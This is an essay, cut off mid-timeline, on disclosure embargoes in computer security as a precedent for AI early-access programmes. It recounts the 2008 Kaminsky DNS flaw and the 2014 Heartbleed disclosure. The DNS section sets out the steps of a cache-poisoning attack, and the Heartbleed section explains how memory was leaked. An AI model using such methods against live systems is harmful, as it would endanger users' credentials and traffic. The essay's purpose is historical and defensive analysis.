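# Embargoed vulnerability disclosure as a precedent for early access to AI models

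## What a disclosure embargo is and why some parties are told first

In computer security, a disclosure embargo is an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to keep it secret until a set date, so that a fix is ready by the time everyone else finds out. Embargoes matter most when many companies' products share the same flaw. A few companies may then know about it for weeks or months before their competitors, their customers and most governments, and someone has to decide which companies to tell. Some AI developers now run similar early access programmes, in which they give selected defenders a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The public gets the model later or not at all. Whether embargoes are a good precedent for these programmes depends on what embargoes are for and how well they have worked.

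A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the product that removes the flaw, but it has no effect until the people who run the product install it.

Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability in a program that runs on a million machines, and no patch exists. If she publishes it, the owners learn that they are in danger and a few may switch the program off, but would-be attackers also learn where to look. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that relays reports between finders and vendors, warns against this. Its guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, argues that a warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. If she says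 nothing, the owners keep using a flawed program, the vendor has no reason to fix it, and anyone who later finds the same flaw can exploit it undisturbed. CERT/CC thinks no formula resolves this dilemma, other than not introducing the flaw in the first place.

Some finders publish everything at once, a practice known as full disclosure. They reason that attackers may already know of the flaw, so users should hear of it as early as possible. Few researchers work this way. In an internet survey reported in *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), 4 per cent of about 400 researchers followed full disclosure and 92 per cent followed some form of coordinated disclosure. The survey probably drew people who already care about disclosure etiquette, but the gap is wide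 enough to remain after allowing for a good deal of bias.

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishing it once a fix is ready or a deadline passes. The finder accepts the harm of staying silent for a limited time to avoid most of the harm of publishing too soon.

### Embargoes and the arrangements near them

An embargo is an informal agreement among the parties who know about a vulnerability not to publish information about it until some future time, as defined in CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* makes explicit that the agreement also covers exploits. An embargo needs an unambiguous end date and time, normally a few days to a few months away, and the parties may not keep extending it to avoid ever publishing. When it ends, they may publish but don't have to.

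A disclosure embargo is less binding than a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract with penalties for breaking it. CERT/CC considers it impractical to sign a new contract for every case when many vendors have to move quickly, though some companies do have standing contracts with their regular partners. Anyone may decline an embargo or leave one. Participants keep to it mostly because the same firms will deal with each other again over later flaws, and a vendor with a record of leaving early may not be told about them.

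People use the word "embargo" loosely, but it differs from pre-notification and from early warning. Pre-notification means telling selected parties about a vulnerability before it becomes public. One party can do that alone, whereas an embargo requires several parties to agree to secrecy. The two usually go together because few finders would confide in a company that had not promised to stay silent. An early warning need not reveal anything secret. On 28 April 2016 the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that a release on 3 May would fix several severe flaws. FIRST offers this as a model because it gave users and vendors five days to arrange staff and plan their testing without giving attackers any useful information.

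A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder or the project will publish a vulnerability, whether or not everyone agrees. GNOME (2026), the project behind a popular Linux desktop, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for issues reported to it from 1 August 2026. CPANSec made a similar cut, from 28 days to 14, for the shared archive of Perl software because, according to its *Revised disclosure delay*, cheap computing power and tools such as large language models have made finding vulnerabilities fast. CPANSec puts the word "embargo" in quotation marks for this period, and treats the 14 days as a default that maintainers can ask to extend.

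Finally, a vendor can publish a patch and admit that a flaw exists while holding back the technical details, as the makers of domain name software did in 2008. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, withholding the details is meant to slow reverse engineering and the writing of exploits long enough for users to protect themselves.

### Five phases and three questions

Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, set out how a coordinated disclosure runs. Art Manion was then technical manager for vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, and he was addressing a US Senate committee about Meltdown and Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors. He listed five phases:

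1. Discovery: the researcher finds the vulnerability.
2. Reporting: she writes to the vendor, or to a coordinator if she cannot reach the vendor or there are too many vendors to reach.
3. Validation and triage: the vendor checks that the flaw is real, estimates how much damage it could do and ranks it against other work.
4. Remediation: the vendor writes and tests a patch, or some other measure that blunts the attack, and plans the announcement.
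5. Public awareness: vendor and finder publish an advisory, with the patch if all has gone well.

An embargo usually covers the period between the second phase and the fifth. The current list, in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adds a sixth phase, deployment, in which the people who run the affected systems apply the fix. This phase matters because the announcement lets attackers read about the flaw, which puts users at greater risk until they install the patch. FIRST notes that users may be slow to do so because they need time to test the patch, fear it will break something, or don't know which components their systems contain.

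Manion thought the phases were easier than the questions he took from CERT/CC's guide, which recur at every phase: "How much information should be released? To whom? And when?" Under an embargo, a short list of parties gets full details immediately, and publication to everyone follows on a named date. Another option is to release a patch to everyone at once and withhold the details until later. CERT/CC's current guide reduces the three questions to two, which each participant keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else who needs to know.

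### One vendor, or many

Disclosure between one researcher and one vendor is "largely a solved problem", Manion told the senators, meaning that both sides can follow established procedures to a result they can generally live with. Individual cases still go wrong. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* warns that a finder may be unable to reach the vendor, or that egos may interfere. But the structure is simple, because the company that receives the report can write the fix itself, without coordinating its schedule with other vendors.

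Manion called multi-party disclosure, in which several vendors must act on the same vulnerability, an unsolved problem. Part of the difficulty is the number of pairs of organisations that must stay coordinated, which is 10 for five organisations and 1,225 for fifty. The rest arises because vendors depend on each other's work, and CERT/CC distinguishes two patterns of dependence.

In a vertical supply chain, many products contain the same flawed component. The component's maker, called the originating vendor, writes one fix, and the downstream vendors, whose products include the component, have to adopt it. Suppose a small firm writes a library (a reusable piece of code) for unpacking compressed pictures, and a photo app, an office printer and a hospital scanner all contain it. Once the firm fixes the library, each of the three manufacturers must build the new version into its own product,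 test it and release it. The app's maker might do this overnight, while the scanner's maker might need months of safety checks. If the library firm announces its fix on the day it finishes, attackers learn about the flaw while the scanner is still vulnerable. The chain can be longer for an Android phone, where a library fix might pass from the library's developer to Google, then to the handset maker, then to the mobile network, before it reaches the phone's owner. In CERT/CC's experience, every extra step lowers the odds that the fix arrives in good time or at all.

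In a horizontal supply chain, several makers have the same flaw in code that each wrote separately, often because they all followed the same faulty design. For example, an imaginary industry standard for electronic door locks might let a phone open a lock with a four-digit code. Five manufacturers follow the standard, each with its own software. Four digits are easy to guess, so all five locks are weak, and each manufacturer must write its own fix. The first to publish reveals how to open the other four makes of lock. CERT/CC regards horizontal cases as the rarer and harder kind. It still counts the 2002 disclosure of flaws in how many products handled SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, among the most complex it has coordinated. The two patterns can also combine, because each manufacturer in a horizontal case may have a vertical chain of customers, as happened with Meltdown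 and Spectre.

Both patterns push towards a common publication date, which is never quite fair. A coordinator will almost certainly overlook some downstream vendor, or make a vendor whose patch is ready wait for others. During that wait, the ready vendor's users run without a patch that already exists.

### Three tiers of notification

Manion proposed notifying parties in three rounds that follow the supply chain. Initial notifications go to the originating vendors, which built the flawed product and are best able to repair it. For Meltdown and Spectre, these were the processor makers Intel, AMD and Arm. Secondary notifications go to downstream vendors and to any originating vendor whose disclosure policy is incompatible with a long embargo. Such a vendor might belong in the initial round on technical grounds, but the others can put off telling it until shortly before publication. A party's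 round therefore depends partly on whether it will keep the flaw secret for long enough.

Tertiary notifications are rare. Manion reserved them for operators of the internet infrastructure that patches travel over, for major service providers such as the large cloud companies, and, when a flaw affects them acutely, for other critical infrastructure and the response teams and information-sharing groups that serve it. Most of these organisations will not work on the fix. They are told early so that the network stays up while everyone downloads patches, systems with very many users are protected promptly, and the official advice is correct on the day of disclosure. This group is the last to be told under embargo, so it can be large without having to keep the secret for long.

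Manion had an institutional interest in having many organisations told early, because CERT/CC had not been involved in handling Meltdown and Spectre before they became public. He conceded, though, that each organisation added makes an early leak more likely.

### Coordinators, lists and guidelines

A coordinator passes reports between finders and affected vendors and sets the timetable with them. It works out whose products contain the flaw, finds a contact at each company, checks the technical claims when finder and vendor disagree, and publishes an advisory when the embargo ends. CERT/CC has done this since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Coordinators need advance notice especially for the advisory. CERT/CC has observed that without notice, they write their instructions in a rush and can get them wrong.

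National response teams do similar work for their own countries. Manion said CERT/CC sometimes shares reports with partner teams in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands to reach more vendors. He doubted that any single global coordinator could handle the volume.

Linux distributions, the groups that package the Linux kernel and other open-source software into complete operating systems, share a private mailing list for flaws that are about to become public. Its rules, in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, limit embargoes to 14 days, with fewer than seven preferred. Reporters seem to use most of the allowed time anyway. Three embargoes in Openwall's records from early 2026 lasted 11.7, 13.7 and 14.2 days.

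FIRST developed its guidelines with the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration because earlier international standards dealt mainly with a single vendor and a single finder. The spring 2020 edition describes the ways a disclosure with many parties can go wrong, with causes and remedies for each.

### Two reasons for telling someone early

Before posting to the Linux list, a reporter is supposed to ask what the recipients could reasonably do during the embargo. The two good answers are that they can make the fix or that they can use it to protect many people.

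Few people dispute that whoever can fix a vulnerability should be told about it early. Keeping it secret from the only company able to write the patch helps only attackers, and CERT/CC's *Working with Others* advises that all known vendors of the affected software *should* be in the embargo. Early notice works less well when nobody knows beforehand who will write the fix. GNOME shortened its deadline partly because people outside the regular team sometimes attempt a fix once a vulnerability has a public identifier, and 90 days of confidentiality only delayed those attempts.

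The second answer covers a cloud company that can protect thousands of customers by patching its own servers, and a response team whose instructions will reach every hospital in a country. For such parties, CERT/CC's wording is "may" rather than "should". The case for telling them early is a matter of degree, since banks, telephone companies and ministries also protect many people and could ask for the same treatment. The Linux list allows very little of this early protection. Members may use what they learn to prepare fixes for their distribution's users and, in rare and extreme cases, to change their own most essential infrastructure in ways that reveal as little as possible. They may not tell their clients or customers, or even send them a fix without explanation.

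## The 2008 DNS fix: patches released together, details withheld

On 8 July 2008 Microsoft, Cisco, Sun and many other vendors released patches for the same DNS vulnerability, which a small group had known about since March. The vendors urged network operators to install the patch without telling them exactly what it was for, and the man who had found the flaw promised to explain it in four weeks. The embargo had held for the 14 weeks before the patches were released, but the details became public 13 days afterwards.

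### DNS and cache poisoning

The flaw was in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A home computer passes each name to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the internet provider. If the resolver doesn't know the address, it asks a chain of other servers until it reaches the one in charge of that domain. It then stores the answer in a cache for a period called the time to live, which can be anything from seconds to days. Until that period ends, the resolver gives the stored answer to everyone who asks.

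An attacker who gets a false address into the cache, which is called cache poisoning, can therefore misdirect every customer who relies on that resolver. A customer who types the bank's correct address ends up at a copy of the bank's site. The attacker can also misdirect email this way, including password-reset messages.

In 2008, most resolvers relied on a random 16-bit query ID to tell real replies from forgeries, accepting only a reply with the same ID as the query. An attacker who couldn't see the query had to guess among 65,536 values before the real reply arrived, but could send many guesses. If 100 forged replies arrived first, the attempt had about a 1 in 655 chance of success. If it failed, the resolver stored the real answer and didn't ask again until the time to live ran out. With a time to live of one day, the attacker got one attempt a day and needed about 655 days on average.

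The time to live existed to spare servers from answering the same question repeatedly. It was not designed as a security measure, but according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), it had become one of the stopgaps that protected DNS.

### Kaminsky's technique

Early in 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security consultant in Seattle, found a way to avoid the wait. *Black Ops 2008* (Kaminsky, 2008), his slides for a later talk, sets out the method. Suppose the target is a bank whose domain is bank.example.

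1. The attacker makes the resolver look up a name that doesn't exist, such as 1.bank.example. A link or an image on a web page is enough to trigger the lookup.
2. The resolver has no stored answer for an invented name, so it sends a query to the bank's own DNS server.
3. The attacker sends 100 forged replies, each with a different guess at the query ID.
4. If every guess is wrong, he moves on to 2.bank.example and tries again immediately.

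The time to live only prevents repeated queries for the same name, and the attacker never runs out of new names.

Winning the race for 83.bank.example would be useless on its own, because nobody visits it. But a DNS reply can also carry additional records, which are extra addresses that save the resolver another lookup. The forged reply refers the resolver to login.bank.example for the answer and gives the attacker's address for that name. As a safeguard, resolvers since an attack in 1997 had accepted extra records only for names within the domain that the replying server was responsible for. The name login.bank.example passes that check, so the resolver stores the false address, even if it already held the correct one.

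Kaminsky told MIT Technology Review that some of his test attacks took as little as 10 seconds. In a recording of the attack in his slides, forged replies leave about a third of a millisecond apart, or roughly 3,000 a second. At that rate, the 65,536 guesses an attacker needs on average take about 22 seconds, which is consistent with some attacks finishing in 10.

### The patch

The weakness was in the design of DNS, so no vendor could remove it alone. The complete remedy was DNSSEC, in which DNS servers sign their answers cryptographically, but it needed changes across the whole internet. The vendors instead made attackers guess a second number, that of the port from which the resolver sends its query and to which the reply must return. Most resolvers chose a port when they started up and kept it, so an attacker could find it out. Patched resolvers pick a random port for each query, which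 is called source port randomisation.

In *Responsible Disclosure* (2008), Sid Faber of CERT, CERT/CC's parent organisation, estimated that randomising source ports added about 14 bits. Together with the 16-bit query ID, this makes 30 bits, or about 1.07 billion combinations.

| | Combinations | Attempts needed on average, at 100 forged replies each | Time needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack, with a one-day wait after each failure | 65,536 | 655 | 655 days |
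| Kaminsky's technique, unpatched resolver | 65,536 | 655 | 22 seconds |
| Kaminsky's technique, patched resolver | 1.07 billion | 10.7 million | 4 days |

The last two durations assume 3,000 forged replies a second. Kaminsky put the odds after the patch at between 164 million and 2.1 billion to one, a range that reflects how many ports different resolvers can use. Either way, the attack was still possible, but the patch made it slow and noisy enough for an alert operator to notice.

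An organisation could install the patch correctly and remain exposed, because many routers and firewalls rewrite port numbers as traffic passes through them. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) warned that such a device could reduce or cancel the patch's benefit.

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had built port randomisation into his DNS program, djbdns, years earlier, and a few other products had it too. It protects against forged replies in general, so a programmer who studied the patch could see that forgery was the problem without seeing how Kaminsky had made it easy. MIT Technology Review reported that the group chose this fix partly because it would hide the exact nature of the flaw.

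### The meeting in Redmond

Kaminsky first told Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a non-profit that distributes BIND, then the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the discovery within minutes and told him never to repeat it over a mobile phone. After that, they discussed it only in person, on landlines or by encrypted email, according to *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* (Davis, 2008). The first notice to CERT/CC went out on 19 March. Vixie rang DNS specialists as far away as Finland and told them to fly to Seattle, without telling them why.

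On 31 March, 16 people met at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, according to Davis and The Irish Times' *A secret solution to a secret problem*. Vamosi (2008), in *The man who changed Internet security*, instead wrote that 16 vendors attended. Kaminsky demonstrated the attack by taking over a BIND server in under 10 seconds. The group agreed to fix the flaw with port randomisation and to release their patches together on 8 July. They needed a common date because attackers routinely compare patched software with the old version to find the flaw.

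Kaminsky also gave the vendors a deadline. He was going to describe the flaw on 6 August at Black Hat, an annual security conference in Las Vegas, whether or not they had finished their patches. In Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem*, Vixie thought it was "good to light the fuse before wandering around showing people the stick of dynamite", and recalled pointing to Kaminsky whenever a company complained about the cost.

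After the meeting, CERT/CC looked in two rounds for other vendors with the same flaw. It first sent a survey that asked which companies had written their own DNS software but gave no details of the flaw. It then sent a detailed technical message with the timetable. Faber estimated that CERT/CC contacted roughly 150 vendors. The survey let CERT/CC search widely while keeping the flaw from companies that had no use for the information.

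Secrecy made the engineering harder. Nominum, whose software ran DNS for large internet providers, had about 40 per cent of American broadband passing through its servers. Sandy Wilbourn, its head of engineering, told only three of his engineers, kept the work on an isolated hard drive and required encryption even for internal email. Davis reported that Nominum had to change the basic workings of its product without the usual testing or outside feedback, so the first real test came when customers switched it on.

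### Who was in the room, and who heard late

Most of the people in Redmond could write a fix or were there to coordinate one. Microsoft, Cisco, ISC, Nominum and CERT/CC had representatives there. The group also included David Ulevitch, founder of the DNS service OpenDNS, and independent DNS specialists such as the German researcher Florian Weimer. Santa Clara Magazine adds Sun and Linux, and MIT Technology Review adds US government officials.

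The big internet providers were mostly absent, although they ran many of the resolvers that attackers would target. When Verizon and Comcast asked Nominum what the patch was for, Wilbourn replied that installing it was extremely important but the reason had to stay secret until August. CERT/CC's (2008) vendor list for the flaw gives 21 April as AT&T's notification date, but it is unclear whether the company received more than the survey. CERT/CC never recorded a reply about whether AT&T's products had the flaw.

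The list names 91 vendors, of which CERT/CC marked 37 as affected, 10 as not affected and 44 as unknown. It had notified 67 of the 91 on either 21 April or 5 May, so most had at least nine weeks before the release. But a coordinator can't make a company check its products. Two companies, Force10 and NEC, first reported that their products were probably or certainly safe and later had to correct themselves.

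Some vendors heard too late to take part in the joint release. CERT/CC notified the developer of dnsmasq, a DNS program it lists as affected, on 9 July, the day after the release. It notified Secure Computing, whose firewalls needed updates, on 10 July. The Linux distribution Gentoo had a month's notice, and Nixu, which sold DNS software, had five days' notice.

Other vendors knew in good time and still shipped late:

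- Apple received its notice on 5 May and released its first patch on 31 July, 23 days after the others and ten days after the details became public. Experts found that the patch did not fully solve the problem, according to ITPro's *Timeline*. The iPhone got a fix in September.
- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its emphasis on security, also had notice from 5 May. It fixed its development version on 9 July but did not publish patches for its stable releases until 23 July, the day the first exploit appeared.
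- QNX, whose operating system runs inside industrial equipment, told CERT/CC in June 2009 that a newer version had corrected the flaw.

None of the three broke the embargo. They simply weren't ready when it ended, and the other vendors released on 8 July anyway.

### A patch without an explanation

At a press conference on 8 July, Kaminsky announced the patches and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw for 30 days, to give companies time to patch.

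The request annoyed many of the people it depended on. Before installing a patch, administrators weigh the danger of the flaw against the disruption the patch may cause, and nearly everything on a network stops if DNS stops. This patch was known to cause trouble with some corporate firewalls. One network administrator complained on a mailing list that he and his colleagues could not tell their executives to "trust Dan". Others noticed that the timetable was ideal publicity for Kaminsky's talk.

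There were also reasonable grounds to think the flaw was already known. Bellovin (2008), in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, reminded network operators that Vixie had described the basic idea of the attack in 1995, under the heading "What We Cannot Fix". David Dagon, a DNS researcher who knew the details, gave the best answer available without revealing them. In a report carried by Information Security News, he argued that the world's DNS vendors would not have released patches together for no reason. That was good evidence that the flaw was serious, but it was less help to an administrator deciding whether to interrupt service that night or wait for the next planned maintenance.

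Kaminsky admitted to Vamosi that he had told too few people because he wanted to prevent leaks. On 9 July he held a conference call with the security researchers Rich Mogull, Dino Dai Zovi and Thomas Ptacek. Ptacek, of Matasano Security, had publicly doubted that the announcement was important. Kaminsky gave them the details on condition that they kept quiet until 6 August. All three were convinced, and Ptacek told his readers to "patch now, ask questions later".

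These men had no product to fix and no large network to protect, the usual reasons for early notice. Kaminsky needed them to vouch for him because, as he told Santa Clara Magazine, "You can't vouch for your own bug." Their endorsement probably persuaded some administrators to patch when they would otherwise have waited, though nobody measured how many. Briefing them also gave the details to people who wrote about security for the public.

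### The guess and the leak

Halvar Flake, a German reverse engineer, thought silence did more harm than speculation, because people needed to understand the threat they faced. He had not been on Kaminsky's call. On 21 July, after reading some basic material on DNS, including the German Wikipedia entry, he published a guess about the flaw. He wrote that the guess was probably wrong and invited corrections.

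Flake's guess was close to right. Later that day, *Reliable DNS Forgery in 2008* (ecopeland, 2008), a post on Matasano's blog, began with "The cat is out of the bag", confirmed that Flake had worked out the flaw and explained the attack. Ptacek apologised within hours. *Kaminsky DNS Flaw Details Leaked Accidentally* (Prince, 2008) quotes his explanation that the post had gone up in error and that Matasano removed it as soon as it noticed. Ptacek acknowledged that he had prepared a description in advance, to publish at the same time as Kaminsky's talk. By the time the post came down, copies had spread across the internet.

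Flake's guess gave readers a plausible theory, but he doubted it himself. Matasano's post removed readers' doubt because it came from a firm whose researcher had already announced that he knew the details.

Exploits followed within two days. Metasploit, a free toolkit used by both security testers and attackers, had a working one on 23 July, and two more appeared on 24 July. On 30 July Faber had confirmation of real attacks. In the best-known attack, on an AT&T server in Texas, customers around Austin who tried to reach Google got a copy of its page that secretly clicked on advertisements. According to a timeline by DNS-OARC, a research group for DNS operators, the victims included the person who wrote the first published exploit. The known damage was small, but cache poisoning leaves few traces and companies rarely disclose it. Kaminsky believed there had been many more cases.

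Kaminsky also told his Black Hat audience that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, had found the flaw 51 hours after the 8 July announcement (Claburn, 2008, *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*). De Boer had started with only the announcement and the patches, and he kept the answer to himself. In his slides, Kaminsky conceded that he had tried to make the flaw impossible to reverse engineer and had failed.

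De Boer's result matters more than the Matasano leak for judging the second stage. It suggests that a skilled and determined person could work out the withheld details in about two days, although they stayed out of the newspapers for 13. A criminal of the same ability could have had the attack by 10 July, when few servers had been patched. On 8 and 9 July, 85 per cent of the servers whose owners tested them on Kaminsky's website were vulnerable. No evidence has emerged that any criminal worked out the attack in that time. Withholding the details probably kept it from the much larger number of people who can use a published exploit but couldn't have devised one.

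### How fast people patched

Faber measured patching using network traffic data from an exchange that ISC ran for security researchers. A patched machine sends its DNS queries from unpredictable ports, so he could tell whether a machine was patched without testing it. Each hour from mid-July to about mid-August, he counted the machines he could see in each of two groups and sorted them by whether their ports were random, fixed or guessable.

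One group was home users' machines, whose queries he observed on their way to a resolver. At the start, 70 per cent were vulnerable. This fell to 47 per cent after the first weekend and barely changed in the second week. Automatic updates probably explain the early drop.

The other group was resolvers observed querying the servers in charge of individual domains. Of these, 62 per cent were vulnerable at the start. The share fell by about 10 points in the first week and by a steady 8 points a week after that. Patching had nearly stopped after a month, with 25 per cent still vulnerable. The resolvers matter more than the home computers, because a poisoned resolver misdirects all of its users rather than one household.

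Faber did not explain how representative his networks were, and his charts appear to begin a few days after the patch, so his starting figures already include the quickest patchers. He also counted machines, so a tiny office server counts as much as one that serves a city. But his figures avoid the main problem with those from Kaminsky's website, which came from people worried enough to run a test. The vulnerable share of that sample fell from 85 per cent to just over 50 per cent by 25 July. In August Kaminsky said that 70 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had patched, and that 30 to 40 per cent of the internet's name servers had not.

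Faber's server data is rough evidence against the complaint that withholding details slowed patching. If administrators had been waiting for an explanation, patching should have sped up after 21 July, when the details became public and exploits followed. Instead, it continued at the same 8 percentage points a week. Many administrators may have been working through a queue that publishing the details could not shorten.

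### Testing Faber's conclusions

Faber judged that responsible disclosure had worked, but he spoke for the organisation that had coordinated the vendors, so he was assessing his own institution's work. Three of his more specific conclusions are worth testing.

Faber's first conclusion was that the long private phase before the patch added minimal risk. Nobody has documented an attack or a public exploit from that period. He also followed chat channels used by hackers, where the reaction to the July announcement was "haha nice", which suggests that they hadn't known for months. But an attacker with a valuable private technique would be unlikely to discuss it in a chat room, and a poisoned cache is easy to miss. Comparing rates of discovery gives a stronger argument. The weakness dated from the design of DNS in 1983, and experts had overlooked this way of exploiting it for 25 years. De Boer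 found it in 51 hours once he knew there was something to find. If a hint makes that much difference, the 14 weeks without one were fairly safe, and far safer than the weeks after 8 July.

Faber also thought the planned 30 days between the patch and the details would have been enough. This is true only in the sense that waiting longer would have protected few extra machines, because patching had levelled off after about four weeks. A quarter of the servers would still have been vulnerable on the day Kaminsky spoke.

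Finally, Faber blamed the early disclosure for attacks before patching was complete. The dates are consistent with this, since the details came out on 21 July, exploits followed on 23 July, and attacks had begun by 30 July. His figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. About 36 per cent of the servers he watched would still have been vulnerable three weeks after the patch, around the time of the first confirmed attack. If the details had come out on 6 August as planned, and attacks had again followed nine days later, the figure would have been about 25 per cent. On this estimate, the leak exposed an extra 11 per cent of the servers to attack, and exposed the other 25 per cent 16 days earlier than the planned disclosure would have. This assumes that nobody with worse intentions would have repeated de Boer's work in the meantime, which is far from certain.

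Kaminsky took a relaxed view of the shortfall. He had hoped for 30 days and got 13, which he preferred to none.

### Was the leak inevitable?

A few days after the details leaked, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *The DNS Vulnerability* that the leak had been inevitable, because too many people knew the secret and clever people who knew only the general idea were bound to speculate. He was surprised that the secret had lasted so long, and had no doubt that it had reached the criminal underground before 21 July.

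He offered no evidence about the underground, and the record does not support his point about numbers well. The secret held for 14 weeks, from the Redmond meeting to 8 July, while it spread from 16 people to engineers at many companies. It broke less than two weeks after Kaminsky told three more people. The size of the group mattered less than what its members had to gain. The vendors would have endangered their own customers by talking, and they had a date on which talking would become safe. Matasano had no DNS software customers, and it had already written an article to publish.

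Schneier's argument about speculation was stronger. Thousands of capable people learned from the announcement that DNS had an important flaw and that port randomisation helped against it, but they were asked not to speculate publicly. De Boer and Flake, both outside the embargo, worked out the flaw. Flake's guess was already public on 21 July, so even if Matasano had kept its promise, anyone with a test server could have checked the guess.

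## Heartbleed in 2014: some were told, most were not

The DNS vendors kept their flaw secret until their patches were ready. Six years later, the embargo on Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the OpenSSL encryption library, ended two days early. OpenSSL published the flaw on 7 April 2014, about eleven hours after the Linux distributions first heard about it. Ubuntu, Cisco, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Yahoo and most other affected organisations had not been told. Google and CloudFlare had repaired their own servers before OpenSSL's developers knew about the flaw.

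### Why a patch was not enough

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between browsers and a large share of the world's web servers, using a protocol called TLS. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added an optional feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and its stated length, and the second sends the message back.

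Vulnerable servers did not check that number. An attacker could send the five letters "hello" and claim that the message was 65,535 bytes long, the largest value the field can hold. The server would copy the five letters into its reply, then keep copying whatever lay next to them in memory until it reached 65,535 bytes, or about 64 KB. Cloudflare wrote on its blog that this memory might include passwords and session cookies, which keep users logged in. Schneier pointed out in *Heartbleed* that an attacker could repeat the request to get a different 64 KB each time, and that the attack left no trace. The patch added a single check that makes servers ignore any request whose stated length exceeds its real length.

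The most valuable data in a server's memory was its private key, which proves to browsers that the site is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site and, if the site's encryption lacks forward secrecy, decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Installing the patch stops further leaks, but if the key has already leaked, the owner must also generate a new key, get a new certificate for it and revoke the old certificate. Because the attack left no trace, owners had to decide whether to do this without knowing if their key had been stolen.

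In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues tracked popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after disclosure. Within a month, 73 per cent of the vulnerable machines had the patch, but only 10 per cent of the sites had replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did, 14 per cent reused the old private key, so the new certificate didn't protect them if that key had been stolen.

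### Who had a head start

The dates below come mainly from Durumeric and colleagues' timeline. The entries for AWS and Yahoo come from *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*, a report by the Australian publisher Fairfax Media in the *Illawarra Mercury*.

| Party | Position | Learned of the flaw | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | First finder, and a heavy user of OpenSSL | 21 March | 17 days |
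| CloudFlare | Content delivery network | 31 March | 7 days |
| OpenSSL team | Originating vendor | 1 April | 6 days |
| Codenomicon | Second finder, a Finnish security firm | 2 April | 5 days |
| NCSC-FI | Finland's national cyber security centre | 3 April | 4 days |
| Akamai | Content delivery network | 4 April | 3 days |
| Red Hat, SuSE, Debian, FreeBSD, ALT Linux | Operating systems | 6–7 April | Under a day |
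| Facebook | Large website | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ubuntu, Gentoo, Chromium, Cisco, Juniper | Makers of products containing OpenSSL | 7 April | None |
| AWS, Yahoo | Cloud provider, large website | 7 April | None |

This is nearly the reverse of Manion's three rounds, in which infrastructure operators come last. CloudFlare, which could protect its own customers but had no role in producing OpenSSL's fix, heard before the OpenSSL team did. The Linux distributions, which had to package the fix for everyone else, heard almost last. Chromium, Google's own browser project, got no advance notice. According to the 2014 news article *How do you fix two-thirds of the web in secret?*, some of Google's smaller services were also unprepared, because its engineers could not risk spreading the secret through the whole company.

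Some distributions gained little from being notified on the final day. Red Hat's notice to the others contained no details but offered them on request. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian later apologised on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security, that nobody from his team had been around that morning to help. Debian started building its updates after OpenSSL's announcement (Perez, 2014, in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*). According to a summary by bennyboy64 in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, Ubuntu, Gentoo and Chromium asked for the details, but the Red Hat employee who had sent the notice had gone to bed. His colleague Seifried (2014) maintained in the same oss-security thread as Perez that Red Hat had staff around the world and would have answered any distribution promptly.

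Several of the dates are uncertain by a day or more:

- Google's logs show that it wrote a patch on 21 March, but the company would not give the date of discovery. People at Google told Fairfax it was no earlier than 1 March, so the head start was at least 17 days and possibly as many as 37.
- CloudFlare gave 31 March as the date of its patch. On 11 April it wrote that it had patched "12 days ago", as Gruber (2014) quoted it, which would make it 30 March.
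- The traffic records that Durumeric's team used show Akamai switching Heartbeat off at least four days before disclosure, slightly earlier than the 4 April notification in the team's own timeline.
- Codenomicon found the bug at about 09:30 on 3 April, Finnish time, according to Eronen (2014) of NCSC-FI, in the oss-security thread. It was still 2 April in California, which probably explains the date in the table.

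The public record doesn't show who told CloudFlare, Akamai and Facebook about the bug. OpenSSL did not tell CloudFlare, according to Danen (2014), another Red Hat employee in the thread. Seifried thought Codenomicon or NCSC-FI might have, but Eronen replied that Codenomicon had told only NCSC-FI, which had told only OpenSSL. CloudFlare had also patched the bug before Codenomicon found it, so neither could have been CloudFlare's source. Google is therefore the most likely source. Mark Cox of OpenSSL told Fairfax that when Google reported the bug on 1 April, it said it had "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo" but did not name them. Google would not comment.

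A friend of one of CloudFlare's security engineers asked for the engineer's encryption key, and disclosed the bug only once they had a secure channel and a non-disclosure agreement. Akamai first said that the OpenSSL team had warned it. After the team denied this, Akamai said the warning had come from someone in the "OpenSSL community". Facebook refused to say who had told it, or when.

### The embargo planned for 9 April

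The oss-security thread and the timeline by Durumeric's team allow a fairly close reconstruction of 7 April. All times are UTC:

- 05:56: Huzaifa Sidhpurwala of Red Hat opened an entry for the bug in the company's tracker. Cox, who worked for both OpenSSL and Red Hat, had just told Red Hat and allowed it to share the details.
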